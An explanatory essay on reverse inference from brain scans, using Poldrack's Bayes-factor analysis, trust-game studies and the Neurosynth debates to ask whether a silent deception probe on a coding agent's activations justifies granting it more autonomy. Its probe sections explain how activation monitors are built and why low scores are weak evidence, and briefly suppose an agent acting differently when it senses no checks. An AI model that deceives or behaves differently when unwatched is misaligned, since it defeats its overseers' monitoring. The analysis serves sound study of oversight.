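# Reverse inference from brain scans, and whether readings of an AI system's internal states can justify giving it more autonomy

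## What brain scans and AI probes measure

In reverse inference, a researcher sees activity in part of a person's brain and concludes that the person is in a particular mental state. Neuroscientists have criticised and defended this step since 2006. Researchers now take a similar step with AI models. They train a classifier on the numbers a model computes internally, then use the classifier's output to conclude whether the model is lying, hiding a goal or aware of being tested. If such conclusions are sound, a developer could use them to decide how much an AI system may do without supervision.

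*Trust in the brain* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an early study in which King-Casas and colleagues scanned 48 pairs of people playing an investment game. One player, the investor, had $20 and chose how much to pass to a partner. That amount tripled, and the partner chose how much to send back. When an investor raised the stake even though the partner had just been unfair, the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, became more active in the partner. Jarrett wrote that this probably reflected growing trust. It is then easy to make a reverse inference by calling the caudate a trust region and concluding that anyone whose caudate is active trusts the person they are dealing with.

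In *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013) scanned 29 adults who played the investor in a trust game against three fictitious partners. The caudate was more active when people faced partners who repaid them a quarter or half of the time than when they faced one who repaid three quarters of the time, and people invested less with the bad partners. This doesn't contradict the earlier caudate finding, which concerned a different role at a different moment of the game. But someone who took the caudate for a "trust region" because of the first experiment would have wrongly concluded from the second that people trusted the bad partners more.

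Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, an AI model that can use tools as well as write text. The agent may edit files in a sealed-off copy of the company's code, and a person approves everything else. The company trains a probe for deception, which is a classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes its input. For a month, the probe's scores never reach the alarm level. The company concludes that the model is honest and lets the agent change the live product without asking. This inference is harder to defend than the one about trust because it treats the lack of a signal as evidence that there is no deception. A probe's scores also stay low when it was trained on the wrong examples.

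### Blood oxygen and activations

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracks blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses more oxygen and glucose, and the body responds by sending more blood than the tissue needs. The surplus oxygenated blood changes the magnetic signal. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, this change is usually between 0.5% and 1.5%, peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after the neural event, and takes 12 to 15 seconds to fade.

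The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one value for each. Logothetis's 2008 review, *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, puts the average voxel in the most cited studies at 55 cubic millimetres and the density of the cortex at 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so each value covers 1.1 to 1.65 million neurons. The review's own total of 5.5 million does not fit its density figure. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives "a million or so". Most researchers also smooth the data, which often makes the effective voxel two or three times larger.

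Better scanners would shrink the voxels, but Logothetis thought the main problem was that the signal reflects the mass action of whole populations of cells. Excitation and inhibition can both raise it. In monkeys, the blood response sometimes stayed strong when neurons had stopped firing altogether. Attention can also change the signal. Recordings from monkeys had shown that most neurons in a visual area called V5 respond to motion in a particular direction. After people watch motion in one direction for a long time, a still image seems to drift. Human studies found a stronger fMRI response in V5 during this illusion and took it as a direct sign of those direction-selective neurons. But illusory motion also draws attention, and the difference disappeared when a later study used a second visual task to keep attention equal.

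Researchers debate even the link between blood oxygen and energy use. In a paper announced by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), Samira Epp and others report that the blood signal can move in the opposite direction to oxygen consumption. Critics reply that much of the mismatch may come from noise in the consumption estimates.

Readings from a neural network have almost none of the limits of brain scans. A network is a program, so anyone who has its weights (the parameters fixed in training) can save any number it computes, at any layer and for every token (a word-sized piece of text). The readings are not delayed or pooled over a million units. Running the same input again gives the same numbers, apart from rounding, and a researcher can change one of them and see what happens. Customers who only receive the model's text over the internet can't do any of this, so in practice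 only the developer and anyone who downloads an open model have this access.

A model's activations are exact numbers, but they have no labels. Suppose a model has 40 layers and, for each token, passes a list of 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next. A response of 1,000 tokens then produces about 164 million activations, none of which is marked as having to do with lying. Researchers can measure these activations more precisely than brain activity, but in both cases they still have to infer which state a measured signal represents.

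### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference starts with a mental process that the experimenter has set going and finds out which brain activity goes with it. Reverse inference starts with the activity and concludes that the process is present. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained in 2006 of an "epidemic" of reverse inference. (In a companion article, Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposed the term "forward inference", but in a narrower sense: using different patterns of brain activity to choose between rival theories of a mental process.)

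Poldrack laid out reverse inference in three steps: area Z was active in this study; in other studies, area Z was active when process X was supposedly going on; so process X was going on here. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The inference would be valid only if area Z were active when process X is engaged and at no other time, and brain regions are rarely that selective. *Reverse inference problem*, a page of notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, attributes this to neurons and circuits usually serving many purposes.

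Poldrack concluded that reverse inference still gives some evidence. By Bayes' theorem, how much depends on selectivity (how much more often the activity occurs with the process than without it) and on how likely the process was to begin with. He also pointed out that the same limits apply to reverse inference from any observable data, including behaviour. A developer who distrusts probes and instead judges a model's honesty by what it writes therefore faces the same limits.

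Researchers train a probe on forward-inference data, which are activations recorded when they know, or think they know, which state the model is in. They then use the probe for reverse inference, to infer the model's state from new activations. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to brain research. Neuroscientists were training classifiers on patterns of brain activity, a practice they call decoding, for more than a decade before computer scientists did the same with artificial neural networks.

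### Training a probe

The usual probe is linear, and the recipe is short.

1. Researchers collect transcripts and label each one as deceptive or honest. One way to get them is to instruct the model to answer truthfully in half of the cases and falsely in the other half.
2. They run the model on each transcript and save the activations at one layer. The choice of layer matters: Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found deception probes near chance in early layers and at their best in the middle ones. To get one list of numbers per transcript, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) averages the activations at layer 20 over all tokens of the response except the last five.
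3. They fit a logistic regression. It gives every activation a weight, multiplies, adds everything up with a constant, and so turns the list into a single score. The model itself does not change; only the weights of the probe do.
4. They choose a threshold. Scores above it raise an alarm.

The third step needs a measure of how wrong a given set of weights is. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which fits such probes at six depths of the model, uses the standard one, the logistic loss. The loss on one transcript is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the label (+1 for a falsehood, −1 otherwise) and s is the score. The loss is about 0.1 for a falsehood that scores +2.2, and 2.3 for one that scores −2.2, where the probe is confidently wrong. Fitting adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all transcripts.

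As a simple example, suppose the layer has only two activations, and the researchers have forty transcripts in which each activation is either 0 or 1, with ten transcripts for each combination. One of the ten transcripts at (0, 0) is deceptive, as are two at (0, 1), eight at (1, 0) and nine at (1, 1). The loss is then lowest with weights of 3.58 and 0.81 and a constant of −2.20. The point (1, 1) scores 3.58 + 0.81 − 2.20 = 2.19. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score, converts this into a probability of 0.9, which matches the share of transcripts at that point that are deceptive. A new transcript with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 would score 1.18, or a probability of 0.77.

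Plotted on a graph, the two weights form an arrow that points mostly along the first axis. The score measures how far a transcript lies along the arrow, and the threshold is a line across it. Researchers call this arrow a "deception direction" in the model. In a real model, the arrow has thousands of dimensions. With so many weights and few transcripts, a probe can fit chance patterns in the sample. Ivanova and her co-authors cite work in which an overly flexible probe memorised randomly assigned labels. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on transcripts that were not used in training.

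### How good is a detector?

Suppose the probe produces the same counts on a new batch of forty transcripts, half of them deceptive. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive transcripts the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest ones it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of deceptive and honest transcripts that the probe classifies correctly, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

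| Alarm when the probability exceeds | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.70 |

Plain accuracy is misleading when deception is rare. If one transcript in a hundred is deceptive, a detector that never flags any transcript is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

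All three rows describe the same probe. Researchers grade a probe without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC (often just AUC), which is the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores higher than a random honest one. With 20 transcripts of each kind, there are 400 possible pairs. The deceptive transcript scores higher in 325 of them and ties in 50. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is again guessing and 1 is perfect.

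To use a monitor, a company has to choose one threshold (a row in the table), which an AUROC doesn't specify. False alarms take up staff time, which is a reason to choose the bottom row, but at that threshold the monitor fails to flag 11 of the 20 deceptive transcripts. Of the thresholds in the table, this one produces the fewest alarms, and the absence of an alarm is the weakest evidence that a transcript is honest.

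### From a reading to a permission

An AI agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. A developer can expand several parts of it separately. One is the set of tools. A coding agent may have only a text editor, or it may also have a command line and internet access. Another is permissions, such as which files, accounts and passwords those tools can access. A third is how long the agent works between reviews, since one that works for ten minutes can do less damage than one that works all weekend. A fourth is whether it may take actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a customer database without a backup, sending an email or paying an invoice. Editing a file under version control is not in this group, because the earlier version can be restored.

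The company's quiet probe justifies the agent's new permissions only if five claims are all true. If the company were 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, it would be only 59% sure of all five.

1. The signal marks the state. The probe's score must follow deception, and not something that came along with it in the training examples, such as fiction, role-play or a hostile tone.
2. The state is real. There has to be something in the model that deserves the name. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, list a formal definition of "lying" for an AI system among the questions still to answer, and without one it is unclear what the labels in the training data stand for.
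3. The model acts on it. A classifier can extract information from activations that the network itself never uses, much as an object might be decodable from the retina although the retina does not recognise objects.
4. The finding holds outside the test. The company's agent will meet tasks, tools and month-long projects that none of the labelled transcripts resembled, and it may behave differently when it has signs that nobody is checking.
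5. The finding justifies the permission. This depends on the stakes as much as on the probe. A reading that misses three deceptions in twenty may be good enough for letting an agent run the test suite on its own, and far too weak for giving it the password to the payment system.

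## The case against inferring mental states from active brain regions

Most of the reverse inferences Poldrack criticized in 2006 were informal. A scan shows activity where nobody predicted it, and the researchers explain it by citing earlier studies that found the same area active. Poldrack admitted that nearly every imaging paper does this, including his own. But sometimes the main conclusion depends on it. In one experiment, people could punish players who had cheated them in an exchange game. The punishers' striatum became active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats during suckling than during doses of cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

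### Clouds and rain

The logical error in reverse inference is easy to see outside the brain. When it rains there are clouds; there are clouds now; so it is raining. That conclusion doesn't follow, because clouds also appear on dry days. But clouds do make rain more likely, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20% of days, there are clouds on 30% of days, and it never rains without clouds:

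P(rain | clouds) = P(clouds | rain) × P(rain) / P(clouds) = 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Out of 100 days, 20 are rainy and 80 are dry. Thirty days are cloudy, including all 20 rainy days and 10 of the dry ones, or 12.5% of dry days. Clouds are therefore 1.0 / 0.125 = 8 times as common on rainy days as on dry ones. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The odds of rain start at 20 / 80 = 0.25, and seeing clouds raises them to 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is again a probability of 0.67.

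In a brain scan, the mental process corresponds to rain, and activity in a brain area corresponds to clouds. The Bayes factor measures how selective the area is for that process. The starting odds, or prior, depend on the task the person is doing in the scanner.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack took his numbers from BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. A comparison is a difference in brain activity between two conditions, such as reading words and looking at a blank screen. He asked how well activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, predicts that a comparison is about language. Neurologists have linked this area with language since the nineteenth century, so the example, if anything, favours reverse inference, as Pessoa (2014) points out in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*.

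Poldrack drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in this area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a Bayes factor of 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. If language had a prior probability of 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 2.26 and the probability rises to 2.26 / 3.26 = 0.69. By a convention traced to Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

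A prior of 0.5 is generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task did not manipulate the process directly, and Poldrack noted that the prior is lower in those cases. An alternative prior is the share of comparisons in the database that were about language, which is 869 of 3,222, or 27%. That is equivalent to odds of 0.37, and multiplying by the factor gives odds of 0.83, or a probability of 0.45. The top row of the table gives the same probability directly. In that row, 166 of the 365 comparisons with an active area were about language, so guessing "language" would be wrong for more than half of them.

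However, the 27% depends on what researchers like to study and which papers went into the database, so it is not a fact about brains. Poldrack listed this kind of selection bias among his open questions.

### When the area is inactive

Poldrack's table contains the numbers needed to calculate what can be inferred from an inactive area, though he did not do this calculation himself. Broca's area was inactive in 703 of 869 language comparisons (80.9%) and in 2,154 of 2,353 other comparisons (91.5%). The Bayes factor for an inactive area is therefore 0.809 / 0.915 = 0.88. Inactivity lowers a 50% probability that language was involved only to 47%, and a 27% probability to 25%.

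A scan with no activity in Broca's area is almost no evidence that language was absent, because only 19% of language comparisons showed activity there. Greater selectivity would hardly change this. If Broca's area were never active without language, but still active in only 19% of language comparisons, activity would prove that language was involved. Inactivity would have a Bayes factor of 0.81, which would lower a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.45.

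An inactive area is good evidence that a process is absent only if the area is nearly always active when the process is occurring. Suppose an area were active in 95% of language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Finding it inactive would multiply the odds that language was involved by about 0.055, lowering a probability of 0.5 to about 0.05. How often a probe fires when the state it is meant to detect is present matters in the same way for the company with the coding agent, whose case for granting more permissions rests on its probe not firing.

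Broca's area is surely active in far more than 19% of language tasks. The figure is probably low partly because, when both conditions in a comparison involve language, the activity they share cancels out. A study may also report its peak a few millimetres outside Poldrack's cube, or miss an effect because it scanned too few people. But a researcher who draws conclusions from a published comparison faces the same problems, so the low figure is the relevant one for judging those conclusions.

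Another objection would remain even with better data. Pessoa points out that different structures can carry out the same function, just as one area can serve many functions. If two systems with no area in common can each carry out a function, no single area is necessary for it, and a person may be performing it while any given area is inactive.

### Smaller areas and finer categories

Poldrack repeated the calculation with cubes of other sizes around the same point.

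| Width of the cube | Bayes factor if active | Probability of language, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

Only the smallest cube gives evidence that rates above "weak" on Jeffreys's scale. When researchers write "Broca's area", they often mean a fold of the brain of about 20,100 cubic millimetres, roughly the volume of a cube 27 mm wide. Many reverse inferences are therefore likely to be weaker than the main example, which has a Bayes factor of 2.3.

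Shrinking the area makes activity more informative but probably makes inactivity less informative. A small cube inside a large one can't be active in more comparisons than the large one, and it will usually be active in far fewer. Suppose the 4 mm cube was active in 3% of language comparisons. With a factor of 4.5 for activity, it would be active in 0.67% of the other comparisons. The factor for inactivity would then be 0.97 / 0.993, or 0.98, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding the cube inactive.

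Poldrack was more worried about BrainMap's labels, which sorted cognition into broad categories such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning, with a few subdivisions like syntax and working memory. Psychologists' theories use much finer distinctions, and nobody had shown that the brain is organised into these categories. He thought powerful reverse inference would require a cognitive ontology, a detailed list of mental processes and the relations between them. He expected that building one would take a consortium, like the one that built a shared vocabulary for genes. A decade later, neuroscientists had only begun to build one (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016).

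Poldrack still did not want to ban reverse inference. He suggested looking at networks of areas, which may be more selective than single ones, and choosing tasks likely to engage the mental process in question. Behaviour can also provide evidence. In a study by Joshua Greene and others, people in a scanner judged moral dilemmas, some of them "personal", such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save several others. Activity in several areas suggested that the personal dilemmas engaged emotion more. People also took longer to call the personal actions appropriate than to call them inappropriate, while the opposite was true for impersonal dilemmas. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it supports the same conclusion without relying on the scan. Poldrack called reverse inference an imperfect tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses that other experiments can test.

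### Trust

BrainMap had a heading for language, but its headings for cognition did not include trust. Researchers have had to define trust by what people do with money.

The idea of a trust region in the caudate goes back to *Getting to Know You* (King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues, 2005), which reported an investment game played in pairs over ten rounds. The researchers took the caudate response of the player who received the investment in rounds where that player then raised the repayment, subtracted the response in rounds where the player then lowered it, and called the difference an "intention to trust". Early in the game, this signal peaked about 10 seconds after the player saw the investment. By rounds 7 and 8, it peaked about 4 seconds before the player saw it.

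King-Casas and his co-authors pointed out that reward signals shift in the same way. In conditioning experiments, dopamine neurons respond at first to a squirt of juice, and later to the light that precedes it. So by the researchers' own account, the caudate may have been tracking an expected reward. They also use "trust" in an unusual way, since a partner who sends more money back is repaying trust, which other groups call reciprocity.

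The researchers wrote that scanning both players meant "replacing inference with a measurement". But they measured blood oxygen, and still had to infer an intention from it. Caltech's *Scientists Use fMRI to Catch Test Subjects in the Act of Trusting One Another* said that the activity "demonstrates" an intention to trust, and BioSpace's headline, *Scan “Shows If People Trust You”*, omitted the word "intention".

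Later teams studied the player who decides whether to trust. Krueger, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Neural correlates of trust*, scanned 22 pairs of strangers who took turns moving first. The first mover could end the game with a small payment for both or trust the other player, who could then share a larger sum or keep everything. In control games, the players chose between a lower and a higher payment. The researchers took trust to be unconditional in the half of the pairs where neither player ever cheated, and conditional in the others.

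In *Oxytocin Shapes the Neural Circuitry of Trust and Trust Adaptation in Humans* (2008), Baumgartner, Heinrichs and colleagues gave 49 investors a nasal spray of either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. Halfway through, the investors learned that their partners had paid them back only about half of the time. The placebo group then sent less money, while the oxytocin group kept sending about as much as before. This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). In a lottery with the same odds and no human partner, neither group changed its behaviour.

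Between them, the three experiments link at least five regions to trust.

| Region | Finding in the trust game | What else researchers connect it with |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate | More active when partners were about to raise their repayments; after the bad news, less active in the group that went on trusting | Expected reward; adjusting behaviour after feedback |
| Paracingulate cortex | More active in decisions to trust than in control games | Thinking about one's own or other people's thoughts and feelings |
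| Septal area | More active in decisions to trust, especially in pairs who never cheated | Social memory, attachment, release of oxytocin |
| Ventral tegmental area | More active in decisions to trust in pairs with some cheating | Comparing expected with actual reward |
| Amygdala | After the bad news, less active in the group that went on trusting | Fear, danger, social phobia |

Findings on the caudate make it hard to infer trust from its activity. King-Casas and colleagues found more activity before an increase in what they called trust, while Baumgartner and colleagues found more in people whose trust had dropped. Wardle and colleagues found the caudate more active when people faced bad partners. They found no significant difference in its activity between people who went on to invest and those who didn't, but only 23 people had enough data for that test, and they acknowledged that it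 may have been too weak to detect a difference. These findings are consistent if the caudate helps people learn what to expect from a partner, but in that case its activity doesn't show whether a person trusts.

The inferences from the other regions have a different weakness. The players in Krueger's control games didn't interact, so trust decisions differed from control decisions in everything that comes with having a partner. The paracingulate activity could reflect guessing what the other person will do, which people also do when they distrust someone. The researchers' account of the septal area was itself a reverse inference. Because the area is involved in releasing oxytocin, and oxytocin increases trust, they surmised that players used the area to encode goodwill.

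Later reviews suggest that the brain is unlikely to have a region dedicated to trust. *Trust Games and Beyond* places the prefrontal activity seen in trust games within the general network for working out what others think. Krueger, Grafman and McCabe (2008), in *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, report that trusting and repaying trust share some brain systems. A later review by Krueger attributes trust to "domain-general large-scale brain networks".

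All of these experiments use forward inference. Calculating a Bayes factor for trust also requires knowing how often each region is active when people aren't trusting anyone. An experiment made up of trust games and a few control games can't measure that rate.

### Voters and iPhones

In November 2007, the New York Times published *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, in which Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007) described scanning the brains of 20 undecided voters while showing them pictures and videos of candidates for the 2008 presidential election. Photos of Mitt Romney set off activity in the amygdala, which the authors took as a sign of anxiety. People who disliked John Edwards showed activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the authors connected this with disgust.

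Four years later, the same newspaper printed the opposite interpretation of insula activity. In *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, branding consultant Lindstrom (2011) described playing the sound and video of a ringing iPhone to 16 people. Their insulas became active, and he concluded that they loved their phones.

Neuroscientists answered both articles. Seventeen of them, including Poldrack, wrote in 2007 that positive emotions and simple arousal also activate the amygdala. Poldrack (2011) published the uncut reply to Lindstrom in *NYT Letter to the Editor*. Its signers, including Colin Camerer, a co-author of the 2005 trust study, objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies and that, in studies of decision making, it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones. The figure of a third comes from a database study by Tal Yarkoni,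 Poldrack and others, according to a passage by Poldrack quoted in Yarkoni (2011), *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*. Craig's *How do you feel — now?* lists bowel distension, orgasm, cigarette craving, maternal love and sudden insight among the things that activate the front part of the insula.

That figure limits how strong Lindstrom's evidence can be. Even if the insula were active every time a person feels love, but also a third of the time otherwise, the Bayes factor would be at most 3. That would raise a 10% prior that people love their phones to 25%. Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, give a lower figure, 20%, for the most active single voxels in the insula. At 20%, the maximum Bayes factor is 5, which would raise the 10% prior to 36%.

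The article on voters also contained a conclusion from weak activity. Still photos of Barack Obama produced less brain activity than those of any other candidate, and Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that he had "yet to create an impression on some swing voters". They gave the scan more weight than a questionnaire completed before it, in which the same voters had rated him relatively high. If the areas they looked at behave anything like Broca's area, weak activity there should have counted for very little against the voters' answers.

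The neuroscientist Martha Farah responded in *This is Your Brain on Politics (Farah Guest Post)* (2007), within a day or so of publication. She saw no sign that the team had mishandled its images, and she thought that scans might one day reveal political attitudes, but she objected that the results could support too many stories. An active insula could mean disgust, but also pain or a sense of unfairness, and an active amygdala could mean anger, happiness or sexual excitement. The team had also divided the data by sex, by opinion of the candidate, by early and late scans, and by photo and video. With so many ways to regroup 20 people, some plausible pattern is almost bound to turn up.

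Farah proposed a test in which the team would scan people looking at pictures of public figures, chosen so that everyone agrees in advance how the viewers feel about them. The team would then interpret the scans without knowing who was in the scanner or whose picture was on the screen, and count how often it was right.

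## The case for reverse inference and the limits of decoding

By 2013, peer reviewers of brain-imaging papers had begun to object to a "reverse inference fallacy". Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, disowned the phrase because he had never rejected the inference outright. Several philosophers and psychologists have defended reverse inference more firmly.

### Comparing two explanations

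The philosopher Edouard Machery published a defence of reverse inference in 2014. Poldrack's Bayes factor compares a process with everything else that people do in scanners. Machery proposed a narrower comparison, in which a researcher with two rival theories about a task asks which one makes the observed activity more probable.

Suppose one theory is that people feel disgust when they read an unfair business offer, and the other is that they are only doing arithmetic. If earlier studies found the insula active in 60% of disgust tasks and 15% of arithmetic tasks, then activity there is four times as probable on the first theory as on the second. It doesn't matter that cigarette craving also activates the insula, because neither theory is about craving. The comparison also avoids the difficulty that arose with Broca's area, where whether activity made language more likely than not depended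 on the choice of prior, because it needs no prior.

Machery's comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because a ratio of 4 favours disgust over arithmetic but both theories may be wrong. Each theory also has to predict a particular rate of activity in the insula. "These people are not disgusted" doesn't, because the rate depends on what they are doing instead. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between two named processes than to showing that one is absent, which is what the company with the coding agent wants to show. To use the method, the company would have to name an alternative to deception, such as honest debugging, and measure how often its probe does not fire during each.

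### Fixing the task

The psychologist Florian Hutzler kept the Bayes factor but argued that researchers should calculate it for the task they are studying. Christoff and Owen (2006) had raised a similar objection in the same year as Poldrack's article. An example with invented numbers shows how much the task can matter.

A database holds 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them from reading tasks. In 50 of the reading comparisons, people sound out the words in their heads, and in the other 50 they recognise the words by sight. Nobody sounds out words in the remaining 900. A researcher wants to use activity in one of two brain areas to infer that a person is sounding out words.

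| | Active during sounding out | Active otherwise | Bayes factor if active | Bayes factor if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, all tasks | 40 of 50 (80%) | 365 of 950 (38%) | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Area A, reading tasks | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| Area B, all tasks | 40 of 50 (80%) | 125 of 950 (13%) | 6.1 | 0.23 |
| Area B, reading tasks | 40 of 50 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 1.1 | 0.67 |

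Area A responds to many things, such as pain and surprise, that seldom occur in reading tasks. Counting only reading tasks therefore raises its Bayes factor for sounding out from 2.1 to 8. The prior also rises, because half of the reading comparisons involve sounding out, compared with 5% of all comparisons. Given activity in area A, the probability of sounding out is 89% among reading tasks and 10% across the whole database.

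Area B responds to print no matter how people read it. It looks selective in the whole database because most tasks there involve no reading. Among reading tasks, its activity is almost no evidence that people are sounding out words. Hutzler's method therefore gives a more relevant Bayes factor, but that factor may be smaller than the one it replaces.

Poldrack accepted the analysis, and noted that he and Anthony Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. But he thought it covered an unusual case. Researchers mostly turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect from a task, so they rarely have earlier data from very similar tasks. An AI developer can generate such data by running thousands of coding tasks and counting how often a probe fires during the honest ones, although the count holds only for tasks like those.

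### Hypotheses and conclusions

Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that people debating reverse inference have failed to distinguish two uses of it. Both are forms of abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a fact to a possible explanation of it. In Peirce's example, someone finds fossil fish far inland and supposes that the sea once covered the land. In weak reverse inference, researchers treat an explanation of brain activity only as a hypothesis worth testing. In strong reverse inference, they accept the explanation because it accounts for the activity better than the alternatives they considered.

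Researchers have done both with Neurosynth, a database that Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced in 2011. Poldrack's 2006 figures came from BrainMap, where people read each paper and enter its results by hand. Neurosynth instead uses a program to extract the coordinates of brain activity from published papers, along with terms that occur more than once in every thousand words. For each point in the brain, it calculates how often papers that use a term such as "pain" report activity there, and how often other papers do. These two rates give a Bayes factor, which Neurosynth combines with a prior of 0.5 for every term to get the probability that a paper uses the term, given that it reports activity at that point.

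This made the database much bigger but cruder. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, count over 10,000 studies and 360,000 points of activity in Neurosynth, compared with 2,600 studies and 100,000 points in BrainMap. But the program can't reliably detect whether blood flow at a point rose or fell, and it uses words in a paper as a stand-in for processes in a brain.

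Even so, the database can correct a hasty reading. Chang and others used it in 2013 to study the insula and found that nearly every kind of task activates its front part, but that this activity is most closely associated with switching between tasks and holding back responses. Neither love, which Lindstrom inferred from an active insula, nor disgust, which Iacoboni and colleagues inferred, had the strongest association.

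Calzavarini and Cevolani's examples of weak reverse inference include a study by Pauli and others of the striatum, the structure that contains the caudate. Pauli's team used Neurosynth to divide the striatum into five zones and found that the one at the back of the caudate was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had mostly attributed to the cortex. Activity in that zone during an investment game might therefore reflect the players' arithmetic rather than trust or reward.

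In another example, Genon and others searched BrainMap for the tasks that activate a small part of the left premotor cortex. The list included long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. Researchers who saw only the deception studies might have called the region a lying area. Genon's team speculated that all these tasks rely on one basic operation, which they later described as processing things in sequence. If a reverse inference used in this way is wrong, researchers have wasted at most an experiment.

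### Pain and the anterior cingulate

In 2015, the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to draw a strong conclusion about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain, towards the front. Researchers had earlier taken activity there as a sign of mental conflict. That inference failed because physical or mental effort activates the same region without any conflict, as *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts.

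Lieberman and Eisenberger compared four explanations of the activity: pain, conflict, executive processes such as planning, and salience (how much something stands out). At all eight points they examined, the z-score for pain was significantly higher than those for the other three. Pain also ranked above the more than 3,000 other terms in the database. They concluded that the region "is selective for pain" and that, of the four processes, researchers could reliably infer only pain from its activity.

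Yarkoni objected to the use of his own database. A z-score measures how surprising an association would be if the two things were unrelated. It grows with the number of studies, so it is a poor measure of the association's strength. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 papers use the term "attention", and 14% of them report activity at a given point in the brain, compared with 10% of the rest. The z-score is about 5.2, but the Bayes factor is only 1.4. If a rarer term occurs in 100 papers, and 20% of them report activity there, compared with 10% of the rest, the z-score falls to 3.3 but the Bayes factor rises to 2.

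Neurosynth also gives pain and memory the same prior of 50%, though pain comes up in only 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%. Suppose activity has a Bayes factor of 4 for pain. The probability of pain rises to 80% from a prior of 50%, but only to 13% from a prior of 3.5%. With a prior of 16%, memory would then be the better guess even if the activity were no evidence for it (a Bayes factor of 1). So the process that the activity supports most need not be the most probable one. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that Poldrack judged by support in 2006 and Yarkoni by probability in 2015, and that neuroscientists have hardly discussed which standard is right. The 3.5% prior for pain is also no more certain to be right than the 27% prior for language was.

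The argument went on for about two years. *Still not selective*, one of Yarkoni's replies, was over 20,000 words long, though many of them were quotations from his opponents. In 2016, Tor Wager, Yarkoni and others published a formal commentary, and Lieberman, Eisenberger and two co-authors replied with posterior probabilities based on what they called "fair priors". Wager, who had helped create Neurosynth, thought it was a wonderful tool for generating hypotheses but could not support conclusions this strong. Yarkoni wrote that activity in the region lets a researcher conclude "almost nothing" about whether a person is in pain.

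Calzavarini and Cevolani find that too pessimistic because methods for comparing explanations of brain activity are still at an early stage. They may be right about the long run. But both sides had the same database and theorem, and they still disagreed about the prior and about which number measures support. Adding more papers to the database would not have settled either question.

### Decoding whole patterns

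Neurosynth's maps treat each point of the brain separately, whereas a decoder weighs all the points together, which can make a large difference. For example, the inferior temporal gyrus, low on the side of the brain, is more active when people recognise objects, but its activity doesn't show whether the object is a face. A decoder can also use activity in the neighbouring fusiform gyrus to determine that.

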